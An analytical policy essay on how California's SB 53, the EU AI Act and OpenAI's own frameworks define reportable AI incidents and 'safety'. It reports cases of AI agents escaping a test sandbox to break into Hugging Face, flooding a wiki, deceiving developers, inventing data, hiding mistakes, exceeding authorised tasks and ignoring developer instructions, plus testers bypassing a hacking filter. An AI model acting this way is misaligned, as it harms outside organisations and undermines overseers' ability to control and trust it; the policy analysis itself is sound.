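- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public may learn little even about events that meet the definition. From 2027, the Office must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year.

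### How the wording narrowed

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 changes that narrowed the later bill "to address opposition concerns". The amendments dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

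An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the wording as it stood in July:

| Part | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or removal | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Over 100 people or $1 billion, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Over 50 people or $1 billion, from a single incident |
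| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | Any, outside a test designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

With the first change, if a spy copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company would not have to report the theft under that part of the definition until it led to someone's death or injury. By then the spy might have had the model for months. Yet in the Act's opening findings, the legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public".

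One change instead broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. But the July wording also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the enacted wording requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would probably fall outside the definition if criminals directed the model at every step.

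The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its registered supporters included Anthropic, the state's labour federation, the University of California and Common Sense Media. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. Some of these positions may have been out of date, because the last amendments had appeared only days before.

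The committee's analysis does not attribute the injury requirement to any one of these groups. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, blamed tech industry lobbying for weakening the bill as a whole. OpenAI is on neither of the committee's lists, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that it had lobbied against the bill.

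### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face break-in

The first part of the definition, which covers model weights, requires death or bodily injury. There were no reports of either, so what the agents reached inside Hugging Face did not matter under this part.

The second part is closer. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight after evading their developer's control, which matches the behaviour in the definition of catastrophic risk almost exactly. But the harm was far too small. OpenAI says the agents accessed limited private data, and no one has suggested losses near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that "harm" from a catastrophic risk need not itself be catastrophic, but that reading would make the thresholds largely redundant.

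"Loss of control" is probably the plainest description of what happened, but the third part also requires death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, damage to "rights in money or property" would have been enough. Hugging Face had to detect, stop and investigate an intrusion into its systems, so there would at least have been a reasonable argument that it had suffered such damage. Deleting the property wording probably made more difference than any other amendment.

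Only the fourth part can apply when nobody has been harmed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may overstate the exclusion, which covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the agents must have used deception against OpenAI, rather than just finding a way past its controls. The event must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer judges first.

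The state believed OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Legal commentators at LawAI were less certain, and thought it "far from clear" whether the break-in had to be reported under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. When the law is this unclear, a company that doesn't want to report an incident can usually find a lawyer to support that decision.

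Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI later published an account, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement. KQED pointed out that nobody in government can say how often models have escaped at companies that kept quiet. California requires companies that have been hacked to disclose certain data breaches, so a company attacked by an AI agent may have to tell the public even though the company running the agent does not.

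### OpenAI's request to widen the law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

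Because it says "could", the proposal would cover near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. It is otherwise narrow. It would cover an agent that nearly stole another company's data, but not one that deceived OpenAI's own staff or filled a public website with messages.

Many people distrusted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted in The Next Web, said OpenAI could also advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, welcomed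 the proposal but found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

The worry about a moat seems overstated, at least for this law. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 2.6 times the amount used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. On the same chips, and at the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that much training would cost about $160 million. A company that can spend that much can probably afford to monitor its agents, although smaller firms will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. Kimura himself thought the proposal might be both self-interested and necessary.

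The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that there was time to act on it. The definition probably survived unchanged. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) still reported the gap on 9 September. Wiener had told KQED in July that he thought the law was strong, but he now called the gap a mistake. In November, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still considering the choices California faced in carrying out the 2025 Act.

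SB 53 provides for an annual review of three of its definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 2027. Nobody has a duty to reconsider the definition of "critical safety incident".

### "Serious incident" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report any "serious incident" without undue delay. The Act's definition is wider than California's. It covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report:

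| Event | Days after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

OpenAI has signed the code in full, and the Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline applies even if no one is injured. As in California, the report goes to officials and not to the public.

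The agents, however, were taking part in a test, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development work on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models still in research or prototyping. Some lawyers therefore argue that the law does not cover tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

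There are good arguments that the reporting duty applies before release. Companies that sign the code promise to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole lifecycle, which would be odd if the duty began only at release. The Act's exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. The second argument is weaker, because real-world testing in the Act means a planned trial.

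The facts may also make the exclusion for unreleased models less useful to OpenAI. The company said the models involved included "GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol had already been released. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would not obviously cover its part in the attack.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, it will presumably have to take a position on the research exclusion. The Commission's fines can be much larger than California's, at up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

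### The wiki posts and the word "misalignment"

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public.

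OpenAI said it had followed its usual procedure for security incidents after the Hugging Face break-in, but had treated the wiki posts as "misalignment", like other odd behaviour it had described in its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

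The distinction has some basis, because the agents had attacked Hugging Face and reached private data there, while in the other case they had written on a nearly abandoned public website and caused no measurable harm. But the label also decided what OpenAI did next, much as "customer convenience" kept General Motors' ignition switch out of the company's recall process. After a security incident, a company normally contacts the victim and perhaps the authorities, but it can publish a research finding when it likes, or never.

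OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU's code, but conceded that the wiki posts did not fit any of the code's categories cleanly. The posts also would not have met SB 53's definition or the one OpenAI had proposed to California two weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's own reporting rules

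OpenAI published a voluntary framework and six new reports on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the framework as a way to track, investigate and disclose misalignment. The term covers cases in which a model's goals or actions diverge from human intentions and values, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). This is much broader than "critical safety incident" because it doesn't require harm.

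The six reports give an idea of what OpenAI thinks qualifies. In one, a model searched public code for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, agents put a workbook on public file-hosting sites despite instructions to use only local files. In a third, models tried to hide their mistakes and invented missing historical data. California would have required a report on any of these only if someone could show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

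Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it. They put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed limit reported |

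An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to keep a case private can appeal to senior leadership. OpenAI may issue a short notice before an investigation ends, but it may hold back details for legal or security reasons.

The framework would have covered the wiki, and few companies promise to publish their products' misbehaviour within days. But it is weakest where outsiders have most to lose. The slowest track is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties, so another incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably go there, while a case in which a model misled only its own developer might be made public in just over a week. OpenAI's employees and executives make every decision, and outsiders have no right of appeal. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own safety framework, but California could not fine it under that duty for missing one of these deadlines unless OpenAI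 writes them into that safety framework.

OpenAI said it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. Until it has them, "misalignment" is so broad that publication depends on which cases the reviewers consider worth publishing. OpenAI said it had observed the first six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin found that the earliest had happened the previous October, 11 months before publication. OpenAI may have discovered that one late, which would suggest that its monitoring had missed things.

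Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a research group that studies AI systems, wants AI to meet the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research. Many security experts told reporters that basic security controls could have prevented many of these events. Calling the events "misalignment" puts the blame on the model, but a company that secures a test environment badly has also made an ordinary mistake. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, accepted that both were to blame.

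### The case for a narrow definition

The industry groups that wanted SB 53 amended objected to mandatory reporting because a company may not know the facts 15 days after it discovers a problem, and because they thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the bill's whistleblower rules and asked for a "brightline threshold" there, because researchers who try new things may disagree about what is risky. The same argument supports a narrow definition of an incident, since death and bodily injury are easy to recognise, but a company acting in good faith could easily misjudge what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

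False alarms are probably a bigger problem. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and break an instruction in one of every 10,000. If each of those counted as an incident, the company would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every report a developer files, and a serious warning could easily get lost among so many. Incidents are also hard to count. One of OpenAI's six reports covered 27 examples of a model writing instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. OpenAI published them as one case, which seems sensible, but another company might have counted 27.

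The third objection is about secrecy. SB 53 also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the industry groups warned that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of these. Incident reports raise a similar worry, because a useful report of a break-in explains how it happened. Newsom's expert group on AI policy also recommended care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to protect the reports and give affected companies time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but a poor reason to require no report at all, especially since SB 53 already keeps the reports out of public records.

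The burden argument also has limits. A rule could exclude trivial disobedience and still cover every case of an agent entering another organisation's systems without permission. OpenAI's proposal to California came close to such a rule. In the summer of 2026, these intrusions were rare enough that each one made international news, so having to report them would hardly have been a heavy burden.

### Hazards and near misses

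Other fields record events that could have caused harm without treating them all as disasters. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes an "AI incident", which has led to harm such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property, from an "AI hazard", which could plausibly lead to an incident but has not done so yet.

The hazard category can be very broad. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classes a company reorganisation as a hazard, reasoning that fewer safety staff make future harm more likely. An AI system wrote that explanation for the OECD's monitor, which collects news about AI. The loose definition does little harm there, because a listing doesn't require anyone to file a report or pay a fine. It would be a bad basis for a legal duty, since almost any business decision might qualify.

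Aviation has finer categories. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, defines an accident mainly by its result, such as a death, a serious injury or major damage to the aircraft. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect the safety of a flight. A "serious incident" falls between the two: an accident was highly probable but did not happen. If two airliners miss each other by a few metres, that is a serious incident, and investigators examine it much as they would a crash.

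The table applies each definition to OpenAI's two cases. The answers are judgements based on the wording, except for the state's own view of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Definition | Hugging Face | The wiki |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Arguably covered, as loss of control that damaged property rights | Probably not covered |
| SB 53, as enacted | Not covered, according to the state | Not covered |
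| OpenAI's August proposal | Covered | Not covered |
| EU code | Covered, unless the research exclusion applies | No clear category |
| OpenAI's September framework | Covered | Covered |
| OECD | Incident | Hazard, or possibly a minor incident |

Aviation engineers know a great deal about how a near collision becomes a collision, but nobody can say with the same confidence how likely the Hugging Face break-in was to lead to something much worse. A "high probability" test would therefore be harder to apply to AI, and developers would dispute it. A list of specific events, such as any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems or any theft of a frontier model's weights, would leave less to argue about.

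Aviation also has a way to address the worry that reporting will expose companies to blame. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Pilots must still report accidents to federal investigators. California could similarly ask AI developers for short, confidential notices of near misses and reserve its fines for companies that conceal them.

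## "Safety" as AI developers define it

In the past ten years, AI researchers have used "safety" to mean at least four things: the absence of accidents, models that pursue the goals their developers intended, the prevention of catastrophe and, more recently, security. OpenAI drew on one of these meanings when it filed the wiki posts under "misalignment". The choice of meaning began to matter legally in January 2026, when California's SB 53 started to hold the largest developers to safety documents they write themselves.

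### From accidents to security

In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper focused on accidents, which it defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from "poor design", a definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss in *What Is AI Safety?* Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way across the room, or cover up a mess because its designers had rewarded it for seeing none. This use of "accident" places responsibility on the designer, whereas in crash reports the word can suggest that nobody was to blame. It does not cover a thief who uses a well-made robot to burgle a house, which researchers classify separately as misuse.

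The policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected in a 2019 Lawfare essay that this split directs attention to the last step before the harm, either a faulty machine or a malicious person, and away from the pressures that led there. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its engineers had already switched off the emergency braking, partly because they wanted the car to look good. AI could also raise the risk of war without any fault or misuse. If better surveillance let one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might launch sooner in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called such dangers structural. They were right that the two categories miss them, but a structural risk is hard to turn into a legal duty because no single company causes it.

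Many researchers meanwhile described their aim as alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early group in the field, feared that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals would come into catastrophic conflict with people. Some researchers came to define the field as preventing that catastrophe, which excludes harms such as a hiring tool wrongly rejecting a million applicants. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper, whose authors include prominent AI researchers, that describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a possible threat to human survival.

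In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, treats the change as an open admission of a shift towards national security and crime. The government's announcement said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

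### The objections from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, think AI developers have taken over a word that already had a good definition. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they call this "safety revisionism" and contrast it with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who devised some of the first methods of risk analysis. Starr thought engineers should calculate a risk and leave society's representatives to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, the same figure Britain's HSE later chose for members of the public.

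Engineers can build to a numerical safety target. Under the strictest standard rating for protective equipment, for example, a device may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times that someone needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers use the engineers' vocabulary without the numbers. To an engineer, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set its targets. Khlaaf and Myers West worry that military buyers will hear a familiar term and assume that the usual tests were done. If they do, the new usage works like one of Stevenson's persuasive definitions, because the term's meaning has changed but buyers still trust it as they did before.

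In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models. They found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the dividing lines.

Pass rates can be badly misleading because they don't account for how often users make each kind of request. In one of the review's examples, an older Claude model refused 98% of test requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content, but real users asked for sexual content more than 100 times as often. At those refusal rates, the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and about 9,000 requests for sexual content in every million queries. These figures count answers, and nobody knows how many of those answers would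 hurt someone.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing about the past, because democratic bodies did not set most of the limits that engineers work to. A private institute chose the 10 ppm limit for benzene before the American government made it law, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 lets a standards committee leave risk assessment to the manufacturer. They also dismissed the danger from autonomous models as "speculative". The break-in at Hugging Face a year later made that look like a mistake, and a hazard analysis that followed their advice might have left out that danger.

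Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, raises a different objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Nobody can call an AI model safe on its own, Dobbe argues, because safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it and the rules they follow. Accurate face recognition can be very dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet airlines fly safely with them because pilots can update them and know how to handle surprises.

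Dobbe also distrusts the phrase "unintended harm", which the field has used since the 2016 paper. Once a developer knows that its models make certain mistakes, it should expect the resulting harm, even if a user may not. General Motors lost a similar argument in *Larsen*, where the judges held that it had to plan for collisions it did not intend.

Dobbe goes too far in concluding that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms because a general-purpose model has no particular setting. A kitchen knife also has many uses, but it can still be safe under Guide 51's definition. Some outputs, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus, are also hazardous in almost any setting, so it makes sense to test the model for them. But Dobbe's main point fits the events of 2026 well. Security experts thought ordinary controls around the models could have prevented many of the incidents,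 regardless of how the models behaved.

Shubhendra Pal Singhal, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that developers' safety frameworks deliver security rather than safety. In computing, a security policy defines what a system may and may not do, and any violation is a breach. Singhal thinks the frameworks work the same way, because the developer sets limits for its model and checks that the model stays within them. Locking a gun in a safe makes the gun secure, but a society is safe only if people do not shoot one another. He also objects to saying that a model "went rogue", since people chose its training data, its instructions and the limits it broke.

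One objection to Singhal's argument is that the frameworks do assess the harm that remains after safeguards. He answers that the developer still picks the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. This is his best point, but it does not show that the frameworks are about security. They describe harm in deaths and dollars, as safety engineers do. Carmakers also assess their own brakes. Renaming the frameworks "security frameworks" would lower the public's expectations and leave the same people making the decisions.

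### The case for a broader meaning

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini want "AI safety" to cover more. On their definition, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI, including bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophe. They point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that the training text contained such material. They therefore want the same conferences to cover both kinds of harm, and think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also warn that a company that limits "safety" to future catastrophes can talk about safety constantly while resisting effective rules.

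Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the engineers' meaning of safety because it would define the field by its methods. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is and look for ways to reduce it. Much AI safety work does something else, such as asking whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, or proposing licences for models that take a lot of computing to train. They add that traditional engineering has no counterpart to a machine that causes harm while pursuing its own goals.

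Their claim that the broad definition would reduce harm the most is nearly circular. They compare an imagined research community that backs whatever work prevents the most harm with others that do the same under some restriction, so the unrestricted community is bound to prevent the most harm. Real funders cannot rank projects that well, and a small field with a narrow question sometimes makes more progress than a large one that studies everything.

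The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, which the broad definition suits. Khlaaf, Myers West and Dobbe mostly care about when someone may call a product safe, and the engineers' definition suits that purpose. A philosopher's paper on power-seeking can be good AI safety research without showing whether a hospital should use a particular model. The problem arises when a developer relies on its reputation for safety research to reassure people about a product it has not tested in the setting where they will use it.

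### What the frameworks count as severe harm

Developers define safety in their frontier safety frameworks, which specify risk thresholds for their models and the safeguards that each threshold triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

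OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm that the company can measure. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI-assisted attack that killed 900 people would fall below that threshold. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

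OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a much lower threshold. The entries for Meta and Anthropic below are based on Singhal's account of their current policies.

| Framework | Severe harm | When the risk is acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee |
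| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | When the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels" | OpenAI, with advice from the same group and sometimes from outside experts |
| Meta, October 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes that Meta identifies in workshops with experts | When catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" | Meta |
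| Anthropic, July 2026 | Includes catastrophic sabotage by a model | For sabotage, when there is a strong argument that the model will not attempt it (a standard Anthropic recommends to the whole industry) | Anthropic, which sets and revises its own thresholds |

None of the tests in the third column is numerical. HSE published numerical limits that anyone can challenge, but an outsider cannot tell how much risk "sufficiently minimize" allows. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the standard "super vague" because it could apply to any level of danger.

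OpenAI's release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, gives some idea of how the company applies the test. Before the release, outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and found six methods that worked on every forbidden request in the test set. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports these results but concludes that the company had sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it could detect and ban people who got through. That judgement may be reasonable, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the evidence, but no one outside the company had to agree with it.

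### How SB 53 binds a developer to its own framework

SB 53 lets each company write its own standard, whereas under incorporation by reference a legislature adopts one that a private committee wrote for a whole industry. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The law specifies these topics but not how strict the answers must be. The developer must follow its framework and may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

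A developer may change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. Gallagher cites a valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, so the maximum fine for one violation is about $1 for every $730,000 the company is worth.

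The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes, makes a sensible argument for this approach. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good standards into law. A rule written in 2025 might have required tests that most models could pass by 2026. SB 53 also gives California a direct way to penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

The weakness is that a detailed promise now carries more legal risk than a vague one. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for each. OpenAI likewise designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and says its Preparedness Framework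 covers the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of the duty concerned two adjacent cells in a table. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model with that label. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

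The safeguards for that level in the Preparedness Framework's table include protection against a misaligned model during "large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use inside OpenAI. They do not mention autonomy. According to the risk description beside them, a model that could get round OpenAI's controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

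The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, read the safeguards box literally. It said OpenAI needed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and that the company did not appear to have them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's answer. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It read the condition in the risk box as also applying to the safeguards, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

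OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework's text. The column is headed "risk-specific" safeguards, so it makes some sense to apply each one only where its risk exists. Elsewhere, the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any area. That entry would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability were enough by itself.

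But the Midas Project's reading is better. The safeguards box includes other conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have added one about autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode also found the text unambiguous. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same principle would make sense here, although SB 53 does not contain it. OpenAI could also have lawfully amended its framework before the release and published its reasons. Instead, it explained what it had meant in a note on page 29 of the model's safety report.

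The evidence about autonomy was weak too. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and had relied on substitutes. The US government's testers reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was still finding new results after tens of hours of work on difficult hacking tasks. Human experts had set it to work, so this does not prove that the model could run an attack alone. But OpenAI treated its uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply safeguards, even though it had applied them when it was uncertain about hacking ability. Justice Marshall objected to a similar choice in the benzene case, where workers had to bear the risk until someone could measure it.

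OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and thought the results suggested that the models had a low tendency to misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, and admitted that this could not prevent harm and would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report.

The legal claim is harder to judge than the wording because it depends on whether SB 53 bound OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework. If the Frontier Governance Framework was the company's legal document at the time, OpenAI could have broken its promise without breaking that part of the law. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release.

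The question came up again in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for internal use. Nobody has shown that those safeguards would have stopped the agents, but the break-in was close to the danger that the disputed box was meant to address, and it happened to another company.

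### Whether the definitions restrain their authors

The strongest evidence that they can is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

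Giving up a flagship model is expensive when rivals release new ones every few weeks, so the standards clearly had some effect. The case is weaker evidence that the published frameworks did, because the reports mention company standards without tying the decision to a particular threshold. The decision could also have had other causes, since a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is a poor product and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the summer's incidents. The delay was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

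The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is also partly evidence of restraint. OpenAI rated the model High without proof that it was, and so committed itself to extra monitoring and to identity checks for some users, but it disputed one safeguard that it had not yet built.

Gallagher gives several examples on the other side. She was writing for the Midas Project, which is a party to the dispute with OpenAI, but much of her evidence comes from the companies' own documents and statements:

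- In August 2025 xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to coding models.
- Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had also run additional ones.
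- Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's case is the most revealing because the company explained itself. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements.

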